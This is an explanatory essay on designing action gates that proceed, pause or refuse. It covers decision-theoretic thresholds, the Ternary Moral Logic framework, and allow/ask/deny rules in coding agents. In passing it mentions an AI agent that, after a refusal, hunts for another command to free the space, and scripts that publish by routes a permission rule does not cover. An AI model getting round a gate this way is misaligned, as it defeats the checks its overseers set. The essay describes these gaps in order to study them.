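# Proceed, pause or refuse: three-state decisions compared with binary and probabilistic outputs in automated action

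## What do binary, three-state and probabilistic outputs each tell a machine to do?

Software that takes actions such as moving a vehicle, deleting data or releasing a payment needs a rule that turns an assessment of the situation into a decision. The gate is the component that applies this rule just before an action runs. Engineers can build the assessment and the gate around three kinds of output. A binary output is either act or do not act. A probabilistic output gives the likelihood of each possible condition, as a single number or as several numbers that sum to one. A three-state output is proceed (carry out the action), pause (withhold it until more information or authority arrives) or refuse (reject it).

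Builders of AI agents call the pause "ask", "hold" or "escalate". In statistics and machine learning, the same idea is called "classification with a reject option", "selective classification" or "classification with abstention". *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) lists these terms and uses its own, "indecisions". Abstention is the broadest term, covering any case in which a system declines to give a verdict, whether or not somebody else then gives one. A pause is narrower because it also gives somebody a task.

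### One deletion request, three answers

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on the company's systems, to free up space by deleting an old project folder that the employee created. The access log shows that two accounts from another team opened files in the folder last month. That team may depend on it, or somebody may have clicked a stale link. Deletion is permanent. A gate sits between the agent and the executor, the code that issues the delete command.

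A binary gate sends the executor a yes or a no. On a yes, the executor deletes the folder. On a no, it drops the command and the agent gets an error message. Neither answer includes the doubt about the other team. The executor gets the same yes whether the log was empty or held those two visits, and the same no whether the folder certainly contains another team's live data or the gate failed to open the log.

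A probabilistic output preserves uncertainty but doesn't specify an action. The executor might receive 0.86, the estimated probability that nobody else needs the folder. A delete command doesn't accept a probability, so other code must compare the number with a threshold, the probability at which the chosen action changes. The folder would be deleted with a threshold of 0.8 but kept with one of 0.9. If nobody designs this comparison deliberately, it tends to get written anyway, perhaps as a line that deletes whenever the number exceeds 0.5, and the company then has a binary gate with a threshold that no one chose.

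A three-state gate could return "pause" for the same folder. The executor then leaves the folder alone, keeps the request open and passes it to a reviewer, the person or second system that resolves pauses. The word "pause" alone doesn't explain the cause any better than "no" does, so the message needs more detail. It should give the reason (two outside accounts, last month), the person who can answer (the other team's lead) and the fallback, which is what the machine does while the pause lasts or if nobody resolves it. For a folder, the obvious fallback is to keep it.

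### Beliefs, truth values and actions

A probability of one half, the value "unknown" and a pause are different kinds of thing. A probability is a belief, expressing how strongly the evidence supports a statement about the world. "Unknown" is the third truth value in some three-valued logics. It applies to a statement such as "another team needs this folder" when neither "true" nor "false" is available, and truth tables define how it combines with other values. A pause is an action the machine takes.

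A truth value does not by itself determine what a machine does. The designers of the database language SQL, for example, gave the value "unknown" opposite consequences in two places. SQL evaluates a comparison as unknown when it involves a missing entry. A query that filters rows then leaves the row out, as if the answer were false, while a constraint that guards a table against bad entries lets the entry in, as if the answer were true.

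A belief does not determine the action either. A gate can sensibly pause at a probability of 0.97 if the folder may hold the only copy of ten years of laboratory records. It can also pause when every relevant fact is certain, if the employee has no right to order the deletion.

To choose an action from a probability, a machine needs to know how much would be lost by each possible mistake. A loss matrix lists these losses, with a row for each action and a column for each true condition. In the folder example, with invented figures, deleting loses nothing if nobody else needs the folder and 40 hours of reconstruction if the other team does. Refusing wastes an hour of the employee's time finding space elsewhere if the folder was safe to delete, and nothing otherwise. Pausing takes ten minutes of a colleague's time in either case, assuming the colleague then gives the right answer. If the probability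 that the folder is safe to delete is 0.86, the average loss is 5.6 hours for deleting, about 52 minutes for refusing and ten minutes for pausing, so the gate should pause. If a backup cuts the loss from a wrong deletion to half an hour, the average loss from deleting falls to about four minutes, and the gate should proceed without asking, even though the probability is still 0.86.

An early design used separate circuits to calculate probabilities and to make decisions. In 1957, C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on machines that read printed characters from cheques and other business documents. In his paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, the first stage computes only how probable the observed signal would be under each possible character. Later stages weight those probabilities by how often each character occurs and by the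 loss assigned to each mistake, then pick the decision with the lowest expected loss. One possible decision is to give no reading. Chow allowed different mistakes to carry different losses, since misreading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than misreading it as a nine. A bank that revised those losses would have had to change only the later stages.

All such arithmetic assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of all the folders that receive 0.86, about 86 in 100 should turn out to be free of other users. If the true figure is 60, the average loss from deleting rises from 5.6 hours to 16, and the gate cannot detect this from the probability alone. The usual abstention rule, known as Chow's rule, withholds a verdict whenever the highest probability falls below a threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*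 (2000) shows that this rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead.

Coverage is the share of cases that a system decides itself. If the gate receives 1,000 deletion requests in a month, proceeds with 800, refuses 50 and pauses 150, its coverage is 85 per cent, because refusals count as decisions. Coverage matters when anyone quotes an error rate, because errors fall as abstentions rise, a relationship Chow (1970) analysed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Ndaoud and colleagues point out that a classifier can reach a tiny error rate by leaving nearly everything undecided, which moves the work onto human experts. They add that some abstention is worth tolerating because, where two classes overlap heavily, even the best possible classifier makes more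 mistakes than its users can accept if it must decide every case. If it leaves the hardest cases to people, it can reach, say, a 1 per cent error rate on the rest.

### Why a gate pauses, and what ends the pause

Quite different troubles can produce the same pause, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Reason for the pause | In the case of the folder | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
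| Evenly balanced evidence | Signs of live use and signs of neglect weigh about the same | Evidence of another kind, such as a question to the other team |
| Missing evidence | The access log did not load | Loading the log |
| Unfamiliar case | The folder sits on a type of storage absent from the gate's training data | Someone who knows that storage; later, training examples from it |
| Conflicting rules | One rule lets creators delete their folders, another protects records during an audit | Someone with the right to rank the rules |
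| Missing authority | The facts are clear, but permanent deletion needs a department head's approval | That approval |

Of the reasons to abstain, balanced evidence most often prompts the wrong remedy. A developer who sees many close calls may want to train the model on more examples, but Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* why this can fail. They call abstention in such regions "ambiguity rejection", and one of its sources is that the available measurements do not determine the answer. If a stale link and real work leave identical traces in an access log, more logs will not distinguish them, but a message to the other team might. Another source is a model whose form is too simple for the pattern it has to learn, and more data will not fix that either.

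Unfamiliar cases, which Hendrickx and colleagues discuss under "novelty rejection", are harder to detect from a probability. Many models extrapolate poorly beyond their training data, and such a model can still return 0.99. A case may be unfamiliar because of a broken sensor, gradual change in the world since training, or an input someone designed to mislead the model. A filter placed in front of the model can catch these cases by comparing each new one with the training data. That filter usually can't detect ambiguity, because it doesn't use the model's output. A gate that should pause for both unfamiliarity and ambiguity therefore needs two detectors, or one model trained to detect both.

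Conflict and lack of evidence can look alike because neither yields a verdict. *Three-Way Decisions-Based Conflict Analysis Models* (2019) separates them by evaluating each object twice, once for acceptance and once for rejection. If exactly one evaluation succeeds, the decision follows; if both or neither succeed, the result is non-commitment. If a gate has no ground for either deleting or refusing, someone should gather more information. If it has grounds for both, as when the creator's right to delete the folder conflicts with the audit, someone needs to make a ruling, because the facts are already known and investigating the folder further would change nothing.

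Missing authority is an even less statistical reason to pause. Ambiguity and novelty, as the machine-learning literature uses the terms, both concern the risk of a wrong prediction. Even a good estimate of whether the other team uses the folder does not supply a department head's approval, so a gate that receives only a probability has to get this information some other way. Ndaoud and colleagues describe another reason to abstain, which depends on the whole stream of cases. Their method leaves a case undecided when deciding it would push accuracy below a target, even if the case is neither ambiguous nor strange, so the person who receives it may find nothing odd about it.

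While it lasts, a pause leaves the folder where a refusal would, but the two differ in what happens next. A refusal closes the request, and the employee can appeal or buy more storage. After a pause, the folder may still go or stay, and somebody has to follow up. The examples in *Learning with Rejection* are additional tests for a patient and a customer representative who takes over a call from an automated telephone system. This work takes resources. In *Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, Yuan and Wegkamp (2010) assume that withholding a decision incurs a smaller loss than making a wrong one. Without that assumption, there would be little reason to withhold a decision. If the pauses go to a mailbox that nobody reads, the employee has in effect been refused without the notice that would have allowed an appeal.

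### Where the third option comes from

During the Second World War, statisticians developed a general theory of tests that allow a third option besides yes and no. *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, by Coleman, recounts how Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered a decision problem while working as analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, and how it led Abraham Wald to formulate sequential analysis. In the test set out in Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the investigator has three choices after every observation: accept the hypothesis, reject it, or make another observation. The test continues until the investigator accepts or rejects. According to Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), the most common application was deciding whether to accept a lot of manufactured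 articles, and the investigator could set the two risks of a wrong decision in advance. There, the third choice always means inspecting one more item from the lot. Chow drew on Wald's decision theory in 1957 but dropped the repeated observations. His machine sees each character once and may decline to read it, and his mathematics represents what happens to the cheque afterwards only as a penalty.

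Yiyu Yao, a computer scientist at the University of Regina in Canada, reached a similar structure from rough set theory, a way of describing a class of objects when the available information cannot tell some members from non-members. His summaries in *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* interpret the theory's three regions as decisions: a positive region for acceptance, a negative region for rejection, and a boundary region for abstaining or deferring. The two thresholds that mark the edges of the boundary region express how much wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection the user will tolerate, and Yao computes them from the losses assigned to the three decisions. "Reject" has different meanings in the three traditions. For Wald and Yao, it means reaching a negative verdict. For Chow, and for most of the machine-learning work that followed him, it means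 giving no verdict, so a "reject rate" of 5 per cent in that literature means that the system abstained on one case in twenty.

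## Why do some designers insist on an explicit pause?

Wald and Chow justified a third option on the grounds that one more inspection or one unread cheque can cost less than a mistake. Designers who want AI systems to have a named pause usually argue instead from what happens in the software between an assessment and an action. Some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

A gate that can answer only yes or no has to approve or refuse every doubtful case. *Research Report Analysis*, a page from a project called Ternary Moral Logic, attributes "unsafe forced errors" to this forced choice. The choice also discards information that would be useful later. Suppose a binary gate refuses 150 doubtful deletions a month along with 50 clearly improper ones. Nobody can tell from its log of 200 refusals which 150 a short message to a colleague would have settled. Engineers can reduce the problem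 by attaching a reason to each refusal, so that the employee can ask the other team and try again. But the request is still closed, and nobody has the job of following it up. An AI agent that receives a refusal may also look for another command that frees the space.

A bare score avoids the rounding but lets each team set its own threshold. The storage team's code may act above 0.5 and the payments team's above 0.95, and perhaps nobody has compared the two policies. *Triadic Logical Structures as Coordination Mechanisms in AI Architectures*, a report on the same project's website, adds that people have to interpret "62.3% confidence" but understand "verification pending" at once.

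That comparison makes the label seem more useful than it is. "Verification pending" doesn't distinguish a near-certain request that needs a signature from one that is only 50% certain, and the software still needs a rule for issuing it. The report calls the thresholds in probabilistic systems arbitrary, but Ternary Moral Logic also pauses when a confidence score falls between two thresholds that somebody has to choose. (Some researchers avoid this step by training a model to produce "TBD" as a separate class.) The argument does show that the executor should receive an instruction, but it gives no reason to discard the score, which can be sent with the instruction.

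The most persuasive argument is that an explicit pause lets engineers prepare for doubtful cases. Once "pause" is a named value, they can decide in advance who will receive such a case, how long that person has and what the fallback is. They can test that path, and an auditor can count pauses separately from refusals. A compiler can also detect code that fails to handle a pause, but not a programmer's failure to decide what should happen at a probability of 0.62. In Rust, for example, the compiler rejects a `match` expression that covers "proceed" and "refuse" but omits "pause".

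Such preparation is more pressing for automated systems because they act so fast. *Execution-Finality Protocol Layer* (2026) is an Internet-Draft, a kind of proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. It points out that the time available to review a request has shrunk to milliseconds, so nobody can intervene before a payment settles or a file leaves the company. It proposes a check before the action takes effect. This argument supports having a check, but a yes-or-no check could meet that need, so it doesn't settle how many possible answers the check should have.

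### Ternary Moral Logic

Lev Goukassian, a software developer, has produced one of the most elaborate designs for an explicit pause. In *Sacred Pause*, he traces the idea to January 2024, when he was in hospital with stage 4 cancer, waiting for urgent surgery. He asked an AI system, and then his doctor, whether they could save his life. He found the AI's answer "fast, safe, and hollow". The doctor paused, looked at him and promised to do his very best. Goukassian took the doctor's silence as a sign of responsibility and set out to give machines an equivalent. The result is Ternary Moral Logic (TML), which its main web page, *Ternary Moral Logic*, describes as a legal and technical framework. The journal *AI and Ethics* published his paper *Auditable AI* in 2025.

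TML assigns +1 to proceeding, −1 to refusing and 0 to the pause, which Goukassian calls the Sacred Pause or Sacred Zero. He condenses the rules into a vow: "Pause when truth is uncertain. Refuse when harm is clear. Proceed where truth is." Two of these rules depend on truth and the other on harm, so they can conflict. Publishing an accurate recipe for a poison, for example, would meet the condition for proceeding and might also meet the condition for refusing. His other descriptions are based on risk instead, so that routine, low-risk actions proceed and dangerous or impermissible ones do not. A TML refusal should come with an explanation and a safer alternative.

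The software needs a way to measure doubt so it can decide when to pause. *From Principle to Practice* describes an Ethical Uncertainty Score, which triggers the pause when it crosses a threshold, and a Clarifying Question Engine, which then prompts the user for missing context. In an article on the Sacred Pause, Goukassian asks other developers to build both.

Goukassian's *The Code That Could Save Lives* gives a short sample program that computes a complexity score from six factors, including the number of people affected, whether the action can be undone and how much harm it could do. If the score is above 0.7, the program pauses. Otherwise, it checks whether the action violates core principles and refuses if it does. This order conflicts with the vow, which requires the program to refuse a plainly forbidden action. If such an action could irreversibly harm many people, it is likely to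 score high on complexity, so the program would pause instead. Checking for violations first would fix this.

Goukassian gives the record as much weight as the pause. Under the rule in *No Log = No Action*, no action can occur until a verifiable log entry exists. Ordinary software writes its logs as a side task and may lose entries when overloaded or failing, which is when investigators most need them. A TML program writes the entry first, computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the entry), and uses the hash to derive the key that unlocks the actuator, the component that acts. If the write fails, there is no key and the system halts. The program also combines the fingerprints of 100,000 decisions into one and posts it to public blockchains, at an estimated $2 to $10 a batch, so that any later change to an entry can be detected. The drawback is that a fault in the logging system stops harmless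 actions along with harmful ones, and the framework allows no emergency exception.

The hardware proposals aim to prevent administrators from switching off the pause, as they could if it were software. One is a coprocessor that can block any output from the main processor. Another uses NULL Convention Logic, a way of building circuits without a central clock, in which logic gates fire only when data arrives. According to *Research Report Analysis*, a zero verdict would turn the data into a NULL token, leaving the gates with nothing to act on. But such circuits already use NULL to separate one piece of data from the next, so the machine would need another signal to show a reviewer that it is holding an action and isn't just idle. *Constitutional Silicon*, a slide deck about Goukassian's sister framework for finance, explains why he wants hardware. A machine can execute a transaction in under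 2 milliseconds, while the cryptographic proof takes 300 to 500 milliseconds to become final.

### Does the zero state hold the action back?

Goukassian's texts and the project's pages give at least five reasons for an explicit pause. One comes from a shorter project page, also titled *Ternary Moral Logic*, which gives the example of a self-driving car whose software proposes crossing a solid white line to overtake. TML keeps the car in its lane and slows it down, while a separate process logs the event and notifies people.

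| Version of the zero state | What happens to the proposed action | What happens next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel logging | It runs without delay | The record shows that the system had doubts | *Ternary Moral Logic*, main page |
| Buffered output | It waits in a buffer | The system releases it once the log entry exists, or halts if the entry is missing or late | *Ternary Moral Logic*, main page |
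| Halt for a person | It stops | A person authorises the system to resume | *Ternary Moral Logic*, main page |
| Timed hardware check | It waits, for 500 milliseconds in high-stakes cases | Passing the checks releases it and failing them blocks it; an unclear result goes to people, with rejection as the default | *Triadic Logical Structures as Coordination Mechanisms in AI Architectures* |
| Safe branch | A preset safe action replaces it at once | People review the event | *Ternary Moral Logic*, shorter page |

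A system that carries out an action while recording its doubts has still proceeded, whatever number it logs. The main page is inconsistent about whether TML works this way. One passage says the zero state never halts execution, but a table matching TML to the European Union's AI Act says it halts execution until a human authorises resumption. The difference matters for a payment that nobody can recall, because a reviewer who reads the record after the payment has gone through can only correct later ones. The attraction of parallel logging is speed. The blurb for the audio version of Goukassian's *How a Terminal Diagnosis Inspired a New Ethical AI System* (2025) promises that TML "keeps AI fast, but adds conscience in parallel".

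The buffered version also has a gap, because the main page's diagram and sample code both release the output once the log entry exists, without checking whether the logged state was +1, 0 or −1. A program that followed them literally would log a forbidden action and then carry it out, unless the decision that reaches the actuator already encodes the refusal.

The timed hardware check withholds the action, but 500 milliseconds is too short for a person to deliberate. The pause gives other software time to work. For a financial transaction, *Triadic Logical Structures as Coordination Mechanisms in AI Architectures* describes automated checks on identity, balance, fraud and legal compliance, followed by a cryptographic signature, which together take about 190 milliseconds. Goukassian's sample program involves a person only when a severity score exceeds 0.8. Otherwise, the function displays a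 message about ethical implications and ends without returning a decision.

Four of the five versions stop the original action from running immediately, so withholding is the more common reading. Anyone who implements TML still has to choose one, and two developers could both claim to follow the framework while their products treat the same doubtful payment in opposite ways.

### Tests and criticism of TML

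The main figures on TML's performance come from Goukassian himself. In *The Code That Could Save Lives*, he reports a trial on 1,000 moral scenarios, with 50 ethics researchers validating the results. Harmful decisions fell from 28 per cent with a binary system to 9 per cent with TML, and accuracy rose from 72 to 90 per cent. People's trust rose from 3.2 to 4.6 on a five-point scale. The article doesn't explain how he chose the scenarios, what the binary system was or how the researchers judged harm.

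It also doesn't report coverage, so readers can't interpret the error rate. TML's harmful and accurate decisions add up to 99 per cent. If a pause counts as neither, TML paused in about 1 per cent of scenarios, which could explain at most about one percentage point of the 19-point fall in harm. The rest would have to come from something else. If the scorers counted pauses as accurate, the accuracy figure includes cases the system didn't decide. The figures fit either explanation, and neither supports the claim that the pause itself improved the decisions.

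As further support, Goukassian notes that the code passes 53 automated tests. These can show that it behaves as its programmer intended, but not that its moral judgements are sound. He also quotes Kimi, an AI assistant, which responded to his explanation of TML by claiming to run a version of it already. Chatbots often agree with their users and have no reliable access to their own workings, so the reply is very weak evidence.

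*Triadic Logical Structures as Coordination Mechanisms in AI Architectures*, the project's own report, is more cautious. It states that "empirical validation remains limited" and that claims about performance rest mainly on architectural reasoning and prototypes. It calls for controlled studies to verify a claimed 63 per cent improvement in auditability. It also describes TML as less suitable where a system must respond within 100 milliseconds, where the stakes are low or where nobody has developed a way to verify the action.

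Independent assessments appear to be scarce. A law blog reposted the abstract of Goukassian's *TML Smart Contracts* without evaluating it. LessWrong, a discussion forum about AI and reasoning, rejected a submission called *Beyond Binary Safety* with an automated notice against text that relies on language models, which didn't assess the framework. The submission includes a satirical story about a G7 summit, in which a fictional European Commission president raises a good objection by asking, "Who decides what counts as 'harm is clear' or 'truth is uncertain'?" The narrator replies that no single institution controls the system. This addresses who has power over the rules, but two honest custodians could still disagree about whether a particular harm is clear.

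Another page on the project's site, *Coordinating Uncertainty in AI with Triadic Logic*, raises the question of whether TML is new or rebrands older mathematics. The project's comparisons with three-valued logic make TML look more novel than it is, since Wald and Chow had already treated the third option as an action. TML is more distinctive in locking the actuator until a log entry exists, but that mechanism would work just as well with a binary gate.

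### Allow, ask and deny in agent software

Ordinary agent software uses a simpler version of the same pattern. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can read files, edit them and run commands on a programmer's computer. It does each of these through a tool call, a request from the language model that other software carries out. The programmer can write rules that set particular calls to "allow", "ask" or "deny". A team might allow the agent to run its tests, have it ask before it publishes code, and deny it access to a file of passwords. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, uses the same three words.

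Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. If a call matches both a deny rule and an ask rule, Claude Code blocks it without prompting the programmer. Goukassian's sample program runs its checks in the opposite order, so it would pause on such a call. When an ask rule applies, the agent waits while the programmer reads the proposed command. The programmer can approve it, or decline and tell the agent what to do instead.

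A team may use an ask rule to require a person's approval before code is published, even when it knows exactly what publishing will do. Ask rules don't measure moral complexity, and often don't measure uncertainty, so an explicit pause can be useful without any theory of machine conscience. But these rules only cover actions that match the patterns people write. If a rule covers one publishing command, a script can still publish by another route without triggering the pause.

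### Why three outcomes?

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services, offers five outcomes: proceed, deny, guide, confirm and transform. Guide sends the call back to the model with advice for another attempt, confirm asks a person, and transform changes the call before it runs. Confirm is an ordinary pause, but guide and transform fit less neatly into three states. Guide rejects the current call but prompts another, and transform lets something run that the model did not propose. The car that keeps its lane when its software proposed overtaking is an example of transform, although TML classifies it as zero.

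The usual three states differ in whether the action runs now and whether the request stays open for somebody to decide. Proceeding runs the action and closes the request, refusing closes the request without running the action, and pausing keeps the request open without running the action. These two distinctions also allow a fourth outcome, in which the action runs now and somebody reviews it later. For example, a bank might release a small payment at once and examine it the next morning, if it can get the money back. TML's parallel logging amounts to this if someone reads the log.

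Logic provides no reason to stop at three values. Jan Łukasiewicz published a three-valued logic in 1920 and later developed systems with more values, including infinitely many. In the 1970s, Nuel Belnap designed a logic with four values (true, false, neither and both) for computers that receive information from several sources. "Neither" represents missing evidence and "both" represents conflicting evidence, which a single "unknown" would merge.

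Decision theory doesn't limit the number of actions, and adding one to a three-outcome gate can be worthwhile. In the deletion example, the probability that nobody else needed the folder was 0.86, and pausing took ten minutes of a colleague's time. Suppose the gate could also archive the folder, an option not available with only three outcomes, and that this takes five minutes of effort if nobody needs the folder and 30 minutes if the other team has to fetch it back. With these invented figures, archiving loses about eight and a half minutes on average, so it is better than pausing.

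Somebody has to write rules for each added outcome, though, test it and explain it to reviewers, and two outcomes that people confuse may be worse than one. Three is best understood as a convenient minimum, the smallest set that separates "no" from "not yet". Many further distinctions fit into the message that accompanies the outcome, as in TML's log entries, which have fields for what triggered the state, the confidence score and the alternative actions. A new outcome is justified when the executor has to do something different. Balanced evidence, a missing log and a missing signature all leave the folder where it is, so one pause with a stated reason covers them. Archiving needs its own outcome because it moves the folder.

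## Where should the boundaries between proceeding, pausing and refusing lie?

The deletion example compared proceeding, pausing and refusing at a single probability, 0.86. A designer also needs to know how likely it must be that an action is safe before the gate proceeds, and how unlikely before it refuses. In decision theory, the best choice at each probability is the one with the lowest expected loss, and the boundaries are the probabilities at which that choice changes.

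### One fixed price for abstaining

Chow's rule covers the simplest case, in which all mistakes are equally bad and all abstentions are equally bad. Let a correct verdict have a loss of 0, a wrong one a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of d, where d is between 0 and 1. If the most probable answer has probability m, giving that answer has an expected loss of 1 − m, the probability that it is wrong. The classifier should therefore give a verdict when 1 − m is no greater than d, which means when m is at least 1 − d, and abstain otherwise. If checking a case by hand is a tenth as bad as an error, the classifier should give a verdict only when m is at least 90 per cent. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the principle more generally, which is to abstain when the expected loss from deciding exceeds the loss from abstaining.

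Hendrickx and colleagues point out that, under this rule, abstaining between two possible answers is only worthwhile if its penalty is less than half the penalty for an error. The likelier answer has a probability of at least one half, so choosing it has an expected penalty of at most half that of an error.

Chow also showed that, if the probabilities are exact, a designer can calculate the error rate from the number of abstentions at each threshold, without checking any verdicts. Cases exactly at a threshold of 0.9 are wrong one time in ten, and those at 0.8 one time in five, so the designer can add up the expected errors from the number of cases that pass each threshold.

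For a gate with two conditions, safe and unsafe, a d of 0.1 means proceeding when the probability of safe is above 0.9, refusing when it is below 0.1 and pausing in between. The pause region is symmetrical around one half because both mistakes are treated as equally bad. That may suit a machine that sorts photographs, but it doesn't suit one that moves a robot arm, where wrongly proceeding can injure somebody and wrongly refusing wastes a few minutes.

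### Two thresholds from six costs

Yao's thresholds allow a different loss for each action under each condition. He writes a loss as λ (lambda) followed by two letters. The first letter stands for the action, with P for accepting, B for deferring and N for rejecting, after the positive, boundary and negative regions of rough set theory. The second is P if the object belongs to the class and N if it doesn't. For a gate, the class is "instructions that the machine should carry out".

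Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies these formulas to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. His gate, which executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in its tests, distinguishes four conditions. Two of them are enough to show how the thresholds work. A clear instruction is feasible, permitted and open to only one reading. An unsafe one breaks a safety rule or comes from somebody with no authority to give it. Derner assigns these costs, in units of one unnecessary question:

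| Action | Instruction is clear | Instruction is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | λPP = 0 | λPN = 20 |
| Pause | λBP = 1 | λBN = 2 |
| Refuse | λNP = 4 | λNN = 0 |

Let π be the probability that the instruction is clear, so that 1 − π is the probability that it is unsafe. The expected cost of proceeding is π × λPP + (1 − π) × λPN, and the other two rows work the same way. Setting the cost of proceeding equal to the cost of pausing gives the upper threshold, α. Setting the cost of pausing equal to the cost of refusing gives the lower one, β:

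α = (λPN − λBN) ÷ (λPN − λBN + λBP − λPP)

β = (λBN − λNN) ÷ (λBN − λNN + λNP − λBP)

The gate proceeds when π is above α, refuses when it is below β and pauses when it is between them. If π exactly equals α or β, the gate proceeds or refuses, respectively, under Yao's rule, but pauses to ask under Derner's. The formulas require α to be greater than β. They also require the loss from pausing to be at least that of the right action and less than that of the wrong one, whichever condition is true.

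Pausing instead of proceeding reduces the loss by 18 (20 − 2) if the instruction is unsafe and increases it by 1 if the instruction is clear. Proceeding therefore has the lower expected loss only when the odds that the instruction is clear are better than 18 to 1, which makes α 18/19, or about 0.95. Pausing instead of refusing increases the loss by 2 if the instruction is unsafe and reduces it by 3 if it is clear. Refusing therefore has the lower expected loss only when the odds that the instruction is clear are worse than 2 to 3, which makes β 2/5.

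| Probability that the instruction is clear | Cost of proceeding | Cost of pausing | Cost of refusing | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 1.03 | 3.88 | Proceed |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.6 | Pause |
| 0.50 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Pause |
| 0.30 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 | Refuse |

Without the option to pause, there is a single boundary, at the probability where proceeding and refusing have the same expected cost. That probability is 20 ÷ (20 + 4), or 5/6. At a probability of 0.9, a binary gate would therefore proceed, at an expected cost of 2.0 compared with 1.1 for pausing.

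A pause is most useful at 5/6, the binary gate's threshold, where proceeding and refusing both have an expected loss of about 3.3 and pausing has one of about 1.2. At one half, pausing reduces the expected loss by only 0.5 because the loss from refusing is already fairly low. The pause region also covers more of the range that a binary gate would refuse (0.40 to 0.83) than of the range it would approve (0.83 to 0.95). Whether pausing mostly prevents good instructions from being refused or mostly stops bad ones from proceeding depends on how many instructions fall in each range.

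The same method works in other fields once someone has set the six losses. *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) gives the example of a bank that approves applicants who are very probably safe, declines those who are very probably risky and sends the rest to manual review.

### More than two conditions

Derner's other two conditions are ambiguous instructions, which have several reasonable readings, and infeasible ones, which need something the robot lacks. Executing an ambiguous instruction costs 5, and asking about it costs nothing. Executing an infeasible one costs 3, and asking about it costs 1. With four conditions, the boundaries are no longer two points on a line. The robot proceeds if the probability of "clear" exceeds 5 times the probability of "ambiguous", plus 2 times that of "infeasible", plus 18 times that of "unsafe". It refuses if 4 times the probability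 of "infeasible" plus 5 times that of "unsafe" exceeds 3. Otherwise, it asks.

Two instructions can both be 90 per cent likely to be clear and still call for different actions. If the remaining 10 per cent is 6 points ambiguous, 2 infeasible and 2 unsafe, the weighted sum is 0.70, which is below the threshold of 0.90, so the robot proceeds. If it is 4 points ambiguous, 2 infeasible and 4 unsafe, the sum is 0.96, so the robot asks. A gate that received only the 90 per cent figure would have to treat both instructions the same way.

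If an instruction is either clear or ambiguous, refusing is never the best action, because asking a question carries a lower penalty in both cases. Derner also points out that if an operator becomes more worried about accidents and raises the penalty for an unsafe execution from 20 to 100, the upper threshold moves from 0.95 to 0.99 but the refusal boundary stays where it was. The robot asks more often but refuses no more than before. In a binary gate, the same change would move the single boundary from 0.83 to 0.96, and the robot would start refusing every instruction between those values.

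### When pausing stops being worthwhile

A pause region does not always exist. As the costs of pausing rise, α falls and β rises until they meet. With Derner's costs for clear and unsafe instructions, doubling both pause costs, to 2 and 4, narrows the region from 0.40–0.95 to 0.67–0.89. Multiplying the original pause costs by 20/7, or about 2.9, brings both thresholds to 5/6. At that probability all three actions have an expected cost of about 3.3, and at every other probability either proceeding or refusing has a lower expected cost than pausing. Tripling the original pause costs puts α at 0.82, below β at 0.86, and pausing between those values has a higher expected cost than either proceeding or refusing.

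How far the penalties for pausing can rise before it stops being worthwhile depends on what the system is unsure about. If an instruction may be either clear or infeasible, pausing stops being worthwhile once its penalties are multiplied by 12/7, or about 1.7, because executing an impossible instruction does less harm than executing an unsafe one. If the instruction may be either clear or ambiguous, pausing remains worthwhile over some range of probabilities whatever the multiplier, because Derner's matrix assigns no penalty to asking about an ambiguous instruction. An operator whose staff are expensive might therefore have the system ask only about ambiguous requests.

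There is also less need to pause when mistakes are less harmful, as the backup made them in the deletion example. If an unsafe action were easy enough to reverse that the loss fell from 20 to 3, the pause region would run only from 0.40 to 0.50. It would disappear if the loss fell below about 2.7.

These results are evidence against treating a pause as good design in itself. Two teams with the same model and probabilities can reasonably make different choices about whether to include a pause if one has a colleague on call and the other would have to wake somebody up.

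### A pause as a purchase of information

A pause can be better than both proceeding and refusing because the gate can receive new information during the pause and change its decision in response. The delay alone doesn't help, since leaving a folder alone for an hour doesn't make it any safer to delete.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that looking at free evidence before choosing never raises the expected loss, and lowers it if some possible finding would change the decision. The proof rests on the fact that, whatever the evidence turns out to be, the decision-maker can still do what it would have done without looking. At a probability of 0.9, Derner's robot would proceed if it couldn't ask. After a free check it could still proceed every time, for the same average loss of 2.0. If some results push the probability below 5/6, it does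 better by refusing in those cases.

Gathering real evidence carries a loss of its own, and Good's reasoning sets a limit on how much loss is worth accepting for it. A perfect answer would let the robot carry out every clear instruction and refuse every unsafe one, with no loss. At a probability of 0.9, the answer can therefore reduce the expected loss by at most 2.0. At 0.99, proceeding has an expected loss of only 0.2, so the robot proceeds despite the remaining doubt, because asking a question would add a loss of 1.

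Derner turns this into a condition for asking. Let q be the cost of the question, and let κ (kappa) be the expected cost of the decision that follows the reply, which may differ between clear and unsafe instructions. Asking is the best choice when

q + π × κ(clear) + (1 − π) × κ(unsafe)

is smaller than both the cost of proceeding at once and the cost of refusing at once. The condition assumes that π is the true probability and that the cost of the later decision depends only on which condition holds.

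It also explains the pause row of the loss matrix. Asking the question adds a loss of 1. If the instruction is clear, the robot then does the right thing, so the total loss is 1. If the instruction is unsafe, the person may insist, and the robot may give in. If it gives in one time in twenty, this adds an expected loss of 20 × 1/20 = 1, which makes the total 2.

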